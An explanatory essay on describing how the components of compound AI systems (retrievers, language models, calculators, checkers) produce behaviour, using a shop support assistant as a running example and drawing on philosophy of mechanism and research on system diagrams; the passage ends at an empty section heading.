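# Describing in plain terms how the parts of an AI system produce its behaviour

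## What is a multi-part AI system, and what does a description of one claim?

A compound AI system does its task through several interacting components. Typical components are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to text), search functions that fetch documents, stores of earlier exchanges, calculators, and steps that check an answer before it is sent. Many customer-service chatbots and coding assistants are compound systems. The people who build, buy, audit or complain about such systems have to explain how they work, mostly in ordinary language. They name the parts, say what each is for, and draw arrows between them.

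The term "compound AI system" first appeared in a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory, according to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025). *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often use it interchangeably with "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program". Under Chen and colleagues' definition, a compound system must combine a language model with something else, so further training of a model on its own does not produce one.

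### Components, interfaces, roles and specifications

A component is a part that someone can single out in a system. The describer partly chooses how finely to divide the system. For example, Chen and colleagues count even techniques for wording a prompt as components, while another engineer might see these only as a setting of the model.

A component's interface is what it receives and passes on, and in what form. A list of inputs and outputs describes only part of this, as the software engineer David Parnas pointed out in 1971 in *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*. According to a 2016 summary of the paper, the usual view of connections as passed parameters and shared data is "a highly dangerous oversimplification", because the real connections between modules are the assumptions they make about each other. A 2003 textbook definition, collected in the Software Engineering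 Institute's *Published Software Architecture Definitions*, lists such assumptions as covering an element's services, performance, fault handling and use of shared resources. Suppose a search function returns an empty list whenever its database is offline, and the next component treats an empty list as proof that no rule exists. The answer is then wrong even though both components keep to the agreed format.

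A role is what a component contributes to the behaviour of the whole system. A role label is a name or short phrase for a component's supposed role, such as "planner". Labels are easy to attach. One system that Lee and colleagues review has language models with the predefined roles "Physicist" and "Mathematician", but the names alone are not evidence of what either model contributes.

A specification states what a component should do, precisely enough for someone to judge its output right or wrong. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) splits this into a statement specification (what the task should accomplish) and a solution specification (how to verify that a result accomplishes it). For a refund calculator, the statement might be "deduct 15 per cent for opened goods" and the verification a set of worked cases with known answers. "Reply helpfully to the customer" is also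 a statement, but it is vague and has no comparable set of cases to verify it. A component's role can differ from its specification. A calculator with a bug violates its specification, and its role in that run is to put a wrong figure into the reply.

### Where the parts come from

Some parts of an AI system are *designed parts*, which means designers chose the purpose of each one beforehand. They include calculator tools and retrievers, which search a collection of documents.

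Other parts are *instructed copies*, meaning the same language model called several times with different instructions. A "planner" and a "critic" may have the same internal numbers and differ only in a paragraph of text. Weber (2026) builds a vocabulary on this fact in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*. Weber's minimal definition of an agent is a component that takes a prompt and returns a response. The prompt determines which agent it is, and the model behind it can in principle be replaced with another.

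*Learned parts* are inside a model. Engineers set the number and shape of its attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. In some models they also include "experts", sub-networks, only a few of which process any given piece of text. Usually nobody assigns tasks to these units. Training adjusts the model's numbers to improve its outputs, and the units may or may not come to specialise in different tasks.

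The three origins mix within a single box on a diagram. A retriever is a designed part, but the common form that Weber describes relies on an embedding model, a learned component that turns each passage into a list of numbers so that a program can compare passages for similarity. The retriever's measure of similarity therefore comes from training, though a designer chose its purpose.

### One question, followed through a support assistant

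Suppose an online shop has a support assistant made up of a retriever, a language model, a refund calculator, a checking step and a short controlling program that carries messages between them. The shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery and deducts 15 per cent for opened goods. On 20 March a customer writes that she has opened the €80 headphones that arrived on 3 March, and asks whether she can return them and how much she will get back.

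1. The controlling program passes the question to the retriever, which compares it with the shop's policy documents and returns the three closest passages. One contains the 30-day limit and another the 15 per cent deduction. The last concerns delivery charges and has no bearing on the case.
2. The program sends the language model the question, the passages, the order record and a standing instruction to answer as a support agent. A language model can only produce text. Here it produces a request to use the calculator, with three values: price 80, days since delivery 17, condition "opened".
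3. The program runs the refund calculator on those values. Since 17 is less than 30, the calculator works out 80 × (1 − 0.15) and returns 68.
4. The program calls the language model again, now with the figure added. The model drafts a reply: the customer may return the headphones until 2 April and will receive €68.
5. The program calls the same model once more under a different instruction, which is to compare the draft with the passages and with the calculator's figure and to output either "approve" or a reason for rejection. The output is "approve", and the program sends the reply.

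The retriever and the calculator are designed parts. The drafting and checking steps are instructed copies of one model. Learned parts inside that model caused the word "opened" to reach the calculator in step 2, and the shop has no description of those parts.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The shop might describe its assistant like this: "The retriever finds the relevant policy, the language model writes the answer, the calculator works out the refund, and a checker compares the answer with the policy and the calculated figure before it goes out." This sentence makes claims about which parts the system has, what each part does, and how the parts affect one another.

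Philosophers of science arrived at the same division when they studied explanation in biology. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organisation. In their example, the heart, the parts are chambers and valves, the operations are contracting, relaxing and blocking backflow, and the organisation is the layout and timing that make blood move in one direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists two rival definitions alongside theirs, one in terms of organised "entities and activities" and one in terms of interacting parts. Both also combine parts, what the parts do, and how they are arranged. Bechtel and Abrahamsen limit their claim to the life sciences, but it is easy to extend to software, because software has designers who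 can often say what they meant each part to do.

They also insist that people do the explaining, using representations of a mechanism, and that the mechanism in the world explains nothing by itself. A representation can describe a mechanism that does not exist, and the shop's sentence can be wrong in this way at three separate points.

*The parts.* Suppose the shop's supplier has added a router that sends short questions to a smaller, cheaper model. The sentence mentions one language model, but there are now two. Its account of drafting, calculating and checking may still be correct. Weber observes that a current chat product may likewise have several models behind it, with a router that selects one for each turn of the conversation.

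A description can list the right parts and connections but be wrong about what a part does. Suppose it says the checker compares the amounts, but the checker actually approves any draft that is polite and contains an amount in euros. The checker does receive the draft, the passages and the figure, and it can stop a reply, but it doesn't compare the amounts. A subtler error of this type would be to say that the language model "looks up the policy". In the assistant above, the retriever picks the passages before the model receives them.

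A description can name the right parts and say correctly what each does, but still be wrong about how they are organised. Suppose the checker compares two amounts, but gets the second from the language model's summary of the calculation instead of directly from the calculator. If the model misreports €68 as €80 in both the summary and the draft, the two amounts match and the draft is sent with the mistake. Even with a full account from the developers, people can disagree about organisation. Anthropic's developers call the company's Research feature an orchestrator-worker system, in which a central agent divides a task and assigns the pieces. Weber places it nearer to the planner-executor pattern, because the lead agent also revises its strategy after seeing results.

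The claims are separable but not wholly independent, because one has to divide the system into parts before assigning them roles, and the right division depends on what one wants to explain. For Bechtel and Abrahamsen, the component parts are those involved in producing the phenomenon of interest. Weber's architecture excludes "guardrail" agents, which check the inputs and outputs of other agents against rules, on the reasoning that they supervise the task but don't help solve it. That convention suits a survey comparing the general build of 22 systems, but for someone asking why the shop paid out €80, it would leave out the most interesting component.

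### What "without a formal model" means

To describe a system without a formal model is to use words, a diagram, or a narrative of one run such as the five steps above. A formal model fixes its terms exactly, so that conclusions follow by calculation or proof. It could take several forms for the support assistant:

- An equation: within 30 days, the refund for opened goods equals 0.85 times the price.
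- A program proof, for instance that the calculator never returns more than the customer paid. Stoica and colleagues point to Coq, a system for writing formal proofs, where a formal specification states what the code must do and a proof demonstrates that it does it.
- A causal model, with defined variables (did the retriever return the deduction rule? which condition went to the calculator? what amount is in the draft?) and a stated dependence of each on the others. From it one could compute what the reply would have been had the retriever missed the rule.

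Some mathematical notations describe whole compound systems. Lee and colleagues represent a system as a directed graph in which each node *i* turns an input *Xᵢ* into an output *Yᵢ* = *fᵢ*(*Xᵢ*; Θ*ᵢ*). The parameters Θ*ᵢ* include numbers, such as a model's weights, and text, such as its prompt. Each connection switches on or off depending on the state of the run, so two questions may take different routes through the same system. This notation makes the claim about organisation exact. It adds much less to the claim about roles, because for a language model *fᵢ* stands for whatever the model does, and the only general way to find its value is to run the model. Chen and colleagues write a compound system more briefly as *f*(*L*, *C*, *D*), for language models, other components and design. A description can therefore use symbols without giving anyone a way to derive the system's behaviour. Lee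 and colleagues wanted a common statement of an optimisation problem (find the system with the best average score on a set of examples), and the graph is enough for that.

Plain language can be precise. Anyone with access to the code can check whether "The checker receives the calculator's own figure" is true. Bechtel and Abrahamsen treat words, diagrams and equations as ways to represent a mechanism. They observe that biologists often go straight from a paper's abstract to its figures, because a diagram shows many interactions at once.

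### Why people settle for plain descriptions, and what they do with them

One reason is that learned components have no exact specification from which to build a formal model. Another is that an engineer, a manager, a regulator and a customer may all need an account of the same refund, and few of them read proofs. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which laypeople's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while domain experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew. The fact that experts find a description natural therefore doesn't show that it is accurate.

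Time and access also matter. Someone who has to stop wrong refunds this afternoon will not build a causal model first, and the product might change before the model is ready. While Weber was still working out the descriptions, products sold as copilots gained capabilities that vendors now market as agents. Outsiders often have only what the vendor publishes. Weber classified all the systems alone and in some cases relied only on the vendor's statements.

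People put the resulting descriptions to four main uses, which do not need the same things from them.

Repairing a system depends heavily on knowing how its parts are organised. If the assistant promises €80, the description shows an engineer where to look: the passages, the values in the calculator request, the figure it returned, and the checker's output. A fault may become visible far from its origin. Zhu and colleagues sketch a case in which a misperception at one step narrows the reasoning two steps later, affects the choice of tool two steps after that, and causes a visible failure only seven steps after the original error.

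Parnas asked which changes one can make to a module without changing the others, and this question is a good test of whether a description supports prediction. Suppose the shop raises its deduction to 20 per cent and edits only the policy document. The calculator will still return €68 while the passages imply €64, so a checker that works as described should reject the draft. Anyone can work this out from the plain description if all three of its claims are true.

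Auditors want to compare the description with evidence from actual runs. Zhu and colleagues report that few deployed systems keep detailed logs of intermediate states or of messages between agents, so auditors have little to check the description against. They propose judging explanations by whether people who use them get better at predicting, preventing and diagnosing failures. That seems the right measure, although the paper offers no experiment to support it.

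Assigning responsibility can require much less. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The page the chatbot linked to ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member answered with a claim about parts, that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website", and held the company responsible for all the information there. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

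Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the decision does not explain where the wrong rule came from. The cause could have been an outdated document, a poor search or an invention by a language model, and each would need a different fix. Stoica and colleagues include the case in a list of failures and suggest, among other remedies, specifying policies that the chatbot's answers can be checked against. The decision does not state whether the chatbot already had such a check.

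## Which words and diagrams are used to describe how the parts work together?

People who explain a compound system borrow words from several trades. Programmers talk about data passed between functions, managers about roles and sign-off, and control engineers about loops, and almost everyone ends up using words for thoughts and intentions. The six descriptions below use different vocabularies of this kind to explain how the online shop's support assistant answers the question about the opened headphones.

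| Vocabulary | The support assistant in these terms |
|---|---|
| Data flow | The retriever receives the question and returns three passages. The language model receives these with the order record and returns a request with three values. The calculator receives the values and returns 68. The model receives 68 and returns a draft. A last call receives the draft, the passages and the figure, and returns "approve". |
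| Boxes and arrows | Customer → Retriever → Drafter → Checker → Customer, with arrows both ways between Drafter and Calculator |
| Workflow pattern | A fixed sequence: retrieval, then a generator that can call one tool, then an evaluator |
| Job titles | A clerk looks up the policy, a support agent writes the reply using a figure from accounts, and a reviewer signs it off. |
| Mental terms | The assistant understood that she had opened the headphones, decided to work out the refund, and made sure its answer was right. |
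| Control and feedback | The checker monitors each draft and blocks any that disagrees with the policy or the calculated figure. |

All six descriptions fit the run, but they differ in what a reader could check against the system and what false conclusions they might lead the reader to draw.

### Data flow

A data-flow description lists what each component received and what it passed on. Anyone with a trace (the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run) can check it line by line. It would reveal the fault where the checker gets the refund amount from the language model's summary instead of from the calculator. It doesn't show what a component did between input and output.

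*Post-Hoc Insights* (Schiese, Perevalov and Both, 2024) presents a demonstrator that generates descriptions of this kind automatically. It runs on Qanary, a framework for question-answering systems in which every component reads its input from one central database and writes its output back there. The database therefore already holds a record of what each component read and wrote, which the demonstrator turns into English using either hand-written templates or a language model. In a preliminary study of about 3,000 experiments, the model-written explanations were almost as good as the template-based ones, and better at putting database queries into words.

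Both methods use only the recorded data, so an explanation can be correct about a component's inputs and outputs but include nothing about how the component turned one into the other. Schiese and colleagues argue that such explanations are more valuable when each component has a clear purpose. That is plausible, but it means that readers guess at the missing steps from the component's role label.

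Control flow, as distinct from data flow, is the order in which steps run and what triggers each one. The shop's controlling program starts every step and carries every message, but it doesn't appear in the data-flow row. Weber separates the two when describing tool use. The model outputs a call with parameters, and the surrounding system, which holds the function and the credentials, executes it. Finding out why the calculator ran twice therefore requires looking at both the model's output and the surrounding system.

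### Boxes and arrows

A diagram shows the whole arrangement at once, but a box or an arrow can mean almost anything. The research on how people draw and read these diagrams is mainly about neural networks and predates most of today's compound systems. Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021), in *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models*, report that every diagram they surveyed had arrows and almost all had English labels, but that the diagrams had very little else in common. A diagram might emphasise the functions of the parts, the shape of the data, a worked example, the paper's new contribution, the names in the code, the mathematics, or labels that match the text. Most mix several of these. Authors usually leave the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, out of the diagram and put it in equations elsewhere in the paper.

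Marshall and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Nefdt that nobody has yet established what the meaningful components of a deep neural network are. This, rather than carelessness, may be why authors cannot settle on a set of boxes. It is a weaker excuse for the support assistant, where a programmer can point to the calculator as a component.

Readers can interpret the same diagram differently. For *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020) interviewed twelve researchers and data scientists and showed them six diagrams from conference papers. Some of the diagrams drew a vector (a list of numbers inside the network) as a row of circles. Two participants took the number of circles literally, one insisting that "if you have four, it means you have four". Five thought the number meant nothing, and three others didn't know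 or would have had to check the paper. One participant found a diagram easy to follow because of its clear arrows, while another complained that the same diagram lacked direction.

The participants also wanted different things from a diagram. Eight of the twelve put "understanding how the system works" among their most important uses, and no other use got more than five votes. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.12 for the top uses, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

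Marshall and colleagues showed participants the diagrams without the accompanying papers and did not check whose reading was correct. The interviews are therefore evidence that trained readers interpret the diagrams differently, but they don't measure how often those readers are wrong. Three participants said they look at the diagram before reading any of the text, so a wrong first impression could easily affect how they read the rest.

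Arrows need particular care because they can mean different things. The same paper cites experiments in which adding arrows to mechanical drawings turned a picture of a structure into a picture of how it functions. It also quotes Zobel, who wrote a guide to writing in computer science, complaining that lines in system diagrams often stand for both control flow and data flow. The shop's diagram has this flaw. The arrow from Drafter to Checker carries a draft. The arrow from Checker to Customer looks the same but stands for permission, because the checker outputs only "approve" and the customer receives the drafter's text.

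#### Fixing what the shapes mean

Van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, tried to remove this ambiguity for hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with explicit rules or logic. "Boxology" is a half-joking name for drawing labelled boxes and connecting them. Ovals stand for processes, which either learn from examples or reason from stated knowledge. Boxes stand for inputs and outputs, which are either symbols or raw data such as images. They draw the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a chain of five shapes: data, learning, symbols, reasoning, symbols. A learned component evaluates board positions and a classical search procedure uses the evaluations, so describing AlphaGo as a single machine-learning system omits the search procedure.

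Van Harmelen and ten Teije checked their patterns against more than 50 papers and found the notation useful for comparing systems. One group of researchers had turned logical formulas into an error measure for training, and others had given networks background knowledge, but both kinds of system had the same diagram. The researchers had not mentioned this similarity in their original papers. Such comparisons are possible because the patterns leave out the techniques inside the blocks, so they don't show whether a block works.

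*Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021) extended the notation. In the extended version, rectangles stand for data or symbols, hexagons for models, ovals for processes, and triangles for actors, meaning people, software agents or robots. The patterns did not yet use the actors. *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Actors* (Meyer-Vitali, Mulder and de Boer, 2021) added actors and their interactions to the patterns, so that the diagrams could cover teams of agents and people.

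For the support assistant, the enlarged notation would show that the €68 comes from a rule and the sentence around it from a trained model. The other vocabularies in the table don't make this distinction. Van Bekkum and colleagues call any step from a general model to a particular case a deduction, including an ordinary pass through a neural network, so an oval labelled "deduce" doesn't necessarily represent a logically valid inference.

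In one of their patterns for explanations, a trained model labels an image, and a separate reasoning system uses the image, the label and background knowledge to construct a justification. They stress that this justification is unrelated to the model's inner workings. If the shop added an "explainer" that received the customer's question, the refund and the policy, the diagram would show no arrow from the calculation to the explainer. A careful reader could infer that the explainer was reconstructing the reason for the refund without access to the calculation.

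According to *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), the earlier boxology patterns let a model infer only symbols or other models, so they could not describe a program that writes text. A 2025 extension added a generative model that infers new data from data. *Hybrid AI Patterns* describes thirteen arrangements of language models and rules. It lists no boxology counterpart for some common ones, including "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", in which fixed rules accept or reject what a model produces.

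#### Tying the boxes to code

A diagram with well-defined shapes can still be out of date. *MATCH* (Vanbrabant, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken, 2025) addresses this by connecting each box to the running program. A developer assigns functions from an existing system to named blocks and joins the blocks in sequence or in parallel. MATCH then generates an interface through which people, or a language model assisting them, can call and sometimes change each block. When someone requests a prediction, the blocks run in the order the developer declared.

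One example is a system for approving loans. A filter rejects implausible applications, such as those with a negative income. A splitter sends the rest to three neural networks, and an aggregator combines their results. A final guard can overrule a rejection if the applicant meets set financial thresholds.

Explanations attach to these blocks. Two established methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output. Other blocks let a user change an input and see the result, search for changes that would have reversed the decision, or show similar past cases. Users can apply LIME to one network or to the whole chain, and the explanations can differ. For example, low income might explain why one network favoured rejecting a loan, even though the applicant got the loan because the other two networks outvoted that one or because the guard stepped in.

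The link to code makes some false descriptions harder to maintain, but developers still choose which parts to expose and how to arrange them. Vanbrabant and colleagues call the resulting overview unambiguous, but it can still leave parts out. Their grammar can join blocks only in sequence or in parallel branches. In the support assistant, the model requests the calculator and the program then calls the model again, so a developer would have to hide that loop inside one block. The paper works with tabular data and reports no user study, so it does not show whether people understand a system better this way.

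### Workflow patterns

A workflow pattern is a named arrangement that recurs across many systems, used mainly to show who or what decides which steps the system takes. In Weber's terms, a workflow in the strict sense follows a sequence that someone fixed in advance, possibly with branches. In a router-worker system, one model call matches a request to one of several predefined tasks, and a specialised worker carries out that task. In an orchestrator-worker system, a central agent assigns subtasks by writing the workers' prompts. In a reason-and-act loop, a single agent alternates between producing reasoning text and calling tools until its output marks the task as complete.

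These differences are easy to miss in a box diagram. The shop's assistant retrieves passages before the language model produces any text, which Weber calls retrieval-augmented generation in the narrow sense. If the model wrote its own search queries, the retrieval would be "agentic". A diagram of either system would show a Retriever box and a Drafter box. But a missing policy passage suggests a fault in the retriever in the first system, while in the second the model may have written a bad query.

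Weber's 2026 classification adds to the pattern names by recording where the user can intervene, how many agent calls a task takes, and what tools the agents have. A typical copilot makes two calls and the user sees the effect of each action, while a coding agent makes an open-ended number of calls and the user sees only the final result. Readers need this information to judge whether a person could have stopped an error, but descriptions of the software alone tend to omit it.

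Weber also concludes that vendors' labels are informative. In this account, "copilot" means a router-worker system, and the newer label "agent" appears alongside multi-step execution planned by a model. The evidence for the claim about copilots is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Of the nine systems labelled copilots, the sources document a router-worker arrangement for four. Weber inferred the arrangement or found it by inspection for two more, and the sources contain no information about it for another two. The ninth, an agricultural research prototype, is built differently. The label is enough for a reasonable first guess about how a commercial product is built, but it is a poor substitute for the product's documentation.

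The more freedom a model has, the less of the system's behaviour a diagram can show in advance. Coelho, Li and Tee (*Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?*, 2025) place systems on a scale from fixed functionality to complete freedom to generate code, and argue for a middle position where a model combines predefined tools. For such a system, a diagram can list the available tools, but only the trace of a run shows which ones the model called and in what order.

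### Job titles, and boxes that share a model

Planner-executor systems are also called "manager-worker" systems, and some descriptions take the workplace comparison much further. Zhu and colleagues list a financial system made of "crews" of agents, whose delegation of roles mirrors the lines of defence that banks use against risk. Job titles quickly show who hands work to whom and who makes the final decision. GitHub uses one to allocate responsibility. Weber reports that the company points out that its product is called a copilot and not an autopilot, because developers should review the code before running it.

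Job titles also bring expectations from human offices, where a reviewer is a different person from the author, with separate knowledge and a separate chance of noticing a mistake. In the support assistant, the "support agent" and the "reviewer" are the same language model given different instructions. Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that builders can use several copies of the same model together in this way. Showing that a component does the job in its title requires separate evidence.

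A drafter and a checker that run on the same model can be counted as one part or two, depending on what someone means to change. If the shop edits the checking instruction, only the checker changes, but if the supplier replaces the model, both do. By Weber's definition they are two agents, because their prompts differ. That count is sensible for describing which agent does which task, but it is misleading for judging whether two checks are independent, because a weakness in the model could affect both. A diagram could prevent this misunderstanding by marking which boxes run on the same model.

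Conversely, one box may contain a whole system. Weber describes an assistant for choosing manufacturing equipment. It looks like a router with workers, but one of the workers is itself a chain of model calls. Weber advises classifying such a system by the level the user deals with and recording the nesting as a property of the worker.

### Mental terms

Mental words such as "reasoning" are the most natural vocabulary for many people and the hardest to check. Mothilal and colleagues reviewed 258 papers about language models published between 2020 and 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They found that 162 papers (63 per cent) explicitly mentioned the models' reasoning, and 117 gave it as a motive for using a model. Many papers accepted the reasoning with little or no scrutiny. Some cited it for tasks such as classifying or summarising text, which researchers who study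 reasoning in models often think can be done without it.

Mothilal and colleagues observe that some researchers use the word "reasoning" only if the model actually followed the steps it wrote down, while others use it if the output is convincing to people. The claim that the assistant "made sure its answer was right" can also be judged by either standard. The stricter one requires that something compared the amounts, while the looser one requires only that the reply reads as if someone had checked it.

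Mental terms save time. "It thought the headphones were unopened" gives an engineer a good idea of what went wrong. But "it" refers to the whole assistant, so the sentence doesn't specify whether the mistake was in the order record, the request to the calculator or only the wording of the draft. "The request to the calculator contained the value 'unopened'" is hardly longer, and anyone with the trace can check it.

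### Control and feedback

In the vocabulary of control, one component observes another and intervenes when something is wrong. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) takes "monitoring and control" from Nelson and Narens's account of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and suggests implementing them as a verifier connected to a generator. In VeriPlan, one of its examples, a language model writes plans and a model checker examines them. A model checker is a program that tests whether a formal description meets stated requirements.

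Describing the shop's checker in these terms requires knowing what it can observe, which the job title "reviewer" doesn't show. The checker receives the draft, the policy passages and the calculator's figure, but no order record. If the drafting model had wrongly sent the calculator "unopened", the calculator would have returned 80 and the draft would have promised €80. The checker would have missed the error because the two figures agreed.

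The checker can output a reason for rejecting a draft, but the shop's description omits where that reason goes. If it goes back to the drafting model, the system has a feedback loop and may produce a better second draft; otherwise, the checker is only a gate. The planner-executor pattern also has a feedback loop, from the workers back to the planner.

### Lists of an agent's parts

Published lists of an agent's parts resemble anatomical descriptions, but they divide the agent in different ways. Zhu and colleagues divide the traditional agent into a perception module that prepares the input, a reasoning module that interprets it with a language model, and an action module that interacts with external tools and produces output. More complex agentic systems add specialised agents, planning, persistent memory and orchestration.

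The same paper defines an agent as a language model, which it calls the "brain", surrounded by perception, memory, tool use and a loop of action and feedback. This definition makes memory part of a single agent, while the list of modules includes it among the additions. The two can be reconciled, since the added memory is persistent and shared, but someone who read only the definition would have a different idea of what an ordinary agent contains from someone who read only the list.

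Weber's prompt-and-response agent doesn't require any of these components, though it may use tools. The prompt can include what others call memory, such as the conversation history, and planning is done by some agents in some architectures.

How the support assistant's parts are classified depends on which list is used. Perception, reasoning and action are stages of processing, whereas memory and tools are facilities that several stages can use. In the three-module list, the retriever counts as perception because it prepares material for the language model, but it is also an external system, which suggests action. In a list organised by facilities it would be a tool, though Weber would not count it as one here because the model never calls it. The checker has no obvious place in the three-module list. Such lists are useful as reminders of what to ask about, but a "planning module" in a list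 is no evidence that a particular system contains a separate part that plans.

### Timing, shared state and influence without an arrow

All of these vocabularies describe order better than time. Suppose a customer asks about a refund two minutes before midnight on the last day of the return period, and the calculator runs before midnight but the reply goes out after it. The boxes, arrows and job titles are the same as for a question asked at noon, though the customer may no longer be able to return anything. When workers run in parallel, a diagram with two side-by-side boxes also doesn't show which finishes first or whether that affects the result. Explanations can also become outdated. In MATCH, a change to a dataset can automatically trigger retraining of the models that depend on it, so an explanation saved in the morning may describe a network that no longer exists in the afternoon.

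Shared state is information that several components can read and change, such as the data in Qanary's central database. An accurate diagram of Qanary would connect every component to the database and none to each other, so it would show almost nothing about which component influenced which. Tracing that influence requires following the individual reads and writes, which Schiese and colleagues record in their explanations. They developed their approach for systems with an orchestrator, in which each component has its own stream of data to the component that called it, and they think it probably applies only to such systems. Such an account would be harder to give for the agents Weber mentions, which have no central control and coordinate through a shared blackboard.

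Some influences don't follow any arrow in the diagram. If the shop's supplier replaces the language model, the drafter and the checker may both start to misread the same policy, although neither has sent the other anything new. If the shop also stores earlier chats, a wrong statement from last month about free returns could appear in today's draft, even though the diagram shows the reply coming only from the policy documents and the calculator. The customer may also copy a sentence from the assistant's first reply into her next question, and the retriever will then search for passages that resemble the assistant's words.

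## When does a description explain behaviour, and how can it be tested?

A description can be true without explaining anything. The shop could tell the customer that its support assistant contains a retriever, a language model and a calculator, and she would still not know how it arrived at €68. Philosophers of science have long debated what an explanation needs besides true statements about parts, mostly using organisms and machines as examples. Several recent papers apply their answers to AI.

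### Explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, distinguishes two ways of explaining what a thing can do. One is to appeal to a general law. Archimedes' principle explains why an object released under water rises if it weighs less than the water it displaces, and the same law applies to objects that sink. The other is to break the capacity down into simpler capacities and say how they combine. An assembly line can build a product because each station can do one task and the stations work in a certain order. Cummins calls this kind of organisation a program, meaning anything that a flow chart could show.

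A component's function is what it contributes to an explanation of the second kind. Cummins defines function relative to an analysis of how a system *s* can do ψ. A component *x* has the function of doing φ in *s* if *x* can do φ in *s* and the analysis adequately explains *s*'s ability to do ψ partly by appealing to *x*'s ability to do φ.

The component must therefore be able to do what it is described as doing. A checker that approves every polite draft containing an amount in euros does not have the function of comparing amounts, even if the shop bought it for that purpose. Cummins accepts that people also use "function" to mean what a designer intended, but he leaves intentions out of his account.

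A component's function also depends on the capacity being explained. In an explanation of how the assistant states the right refund, the retriever's function is to supply the deduction rule. The passage on delivery charges is irrelevant to that explanation, though it would be central to explaining how the assistant answers a question about postage.

A part's function seldom explains why the part exists. It does for the pointer on an ordinary sundial, which is there because someone wanted to tell the time. Cummins imagines a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have used as a sundial for centuries. The stone has the same function as the pointer, but that function doesn't explain how the stone got there. The shop's calculator is like the ordinary sundial. The learned parts of a language model fit neither case well, because training favours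 changes that reduce errors, but nobody chose a job for any particular part.

Cummins thought that an analysis explains more if the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain, if they are of a different type, and if their organisation accounts for more of the result. By this standard, "The calculator checks that 17 is less than 30 and multiplies 80 by 0.85" explains much more than "The language model writes the answer", because writing the answer takes most of the sophistication that needed explaining. Descriptions of compound AI systems are especially prone to this weakness, since one component often has most of the system's ability.

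### Systems that divide cleanly and systems that don't

This way of explaining works only if the parts can be studied separately. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a class of systems that allow this, called nearly decomposable systems. Interactions within each subsystem are strong, while interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behaviour.

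Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and poorly insulating partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building has almost the same temperature. Once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

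To put the condition mathematically, let *rᵢⱼ* be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of temperature difference between them. In a table of these rates with the cubicles listed room by room, the large values form square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is zero or below some small number ε.

The support assistant meets this condition only in part. The retriever makes many comparisons and passes on three passages, and no other component needs information about the comparisons. This small interface keeps the components' internal workings separate, but a message between components can still matter far more than heat leaking through a wall. For example, the single word "opened" changes the refund by €12.

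Simon also gave a reason to expect complex systems to divide into parts. Suppose two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 pieces, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker is interrupted. One builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten pieces, and the other builds each watch as a single assembly. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each piece added, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Complex things that evolve are therefore likely to consist of stable parts. It is unclear how far this applies to neural networks, because training adjusts numbers throughout a network together instead of joining finished pieces. Simon warned that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that lack such a structure.

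Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, studied how biologists find the parts of a system. Decomposition distinguishes the system's components, and localisation assigns functions to particular structures. They treat both as useful strategies that can fail, because nature is not always decomposable. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* quotes a passage saying that the strategies assume "each component operating primarily according to its own intrinsically determined principles".

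Decomposition fails if the system doesn't perform the supposed sub-tasks separately. Suppose the shop lets the language model write its own search queries and search again after reading the results. "Finding the policy" and "interpreting the policy" would then be hard to separate, because each new search would depend on how the model had interpreted the previous passages.

Localisation fails when someone assigns a task to the wrong part, or to one part when several share it. The shop might say that the calculator handles the time limit. The calculator compares 17 with 30, but the language model worked out that 17 days had passed. The model also supplied the date in "until 2 April", because the calculator returned only the number 68. The shop's description doesn't mention that any component works out a deadline.

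Philosophers disagree about how serious such failures are. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both strategies. Burnston (2021), in *Getting over Atomism*, replies to arguments of this kind that a system can still be decomposed even if a part's role changes with context. On Burnston's view, the description has to include the context. That seems right for the assistant's language model, which drafts under one instruction and checks under another.

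### From a sketch to a mechanism

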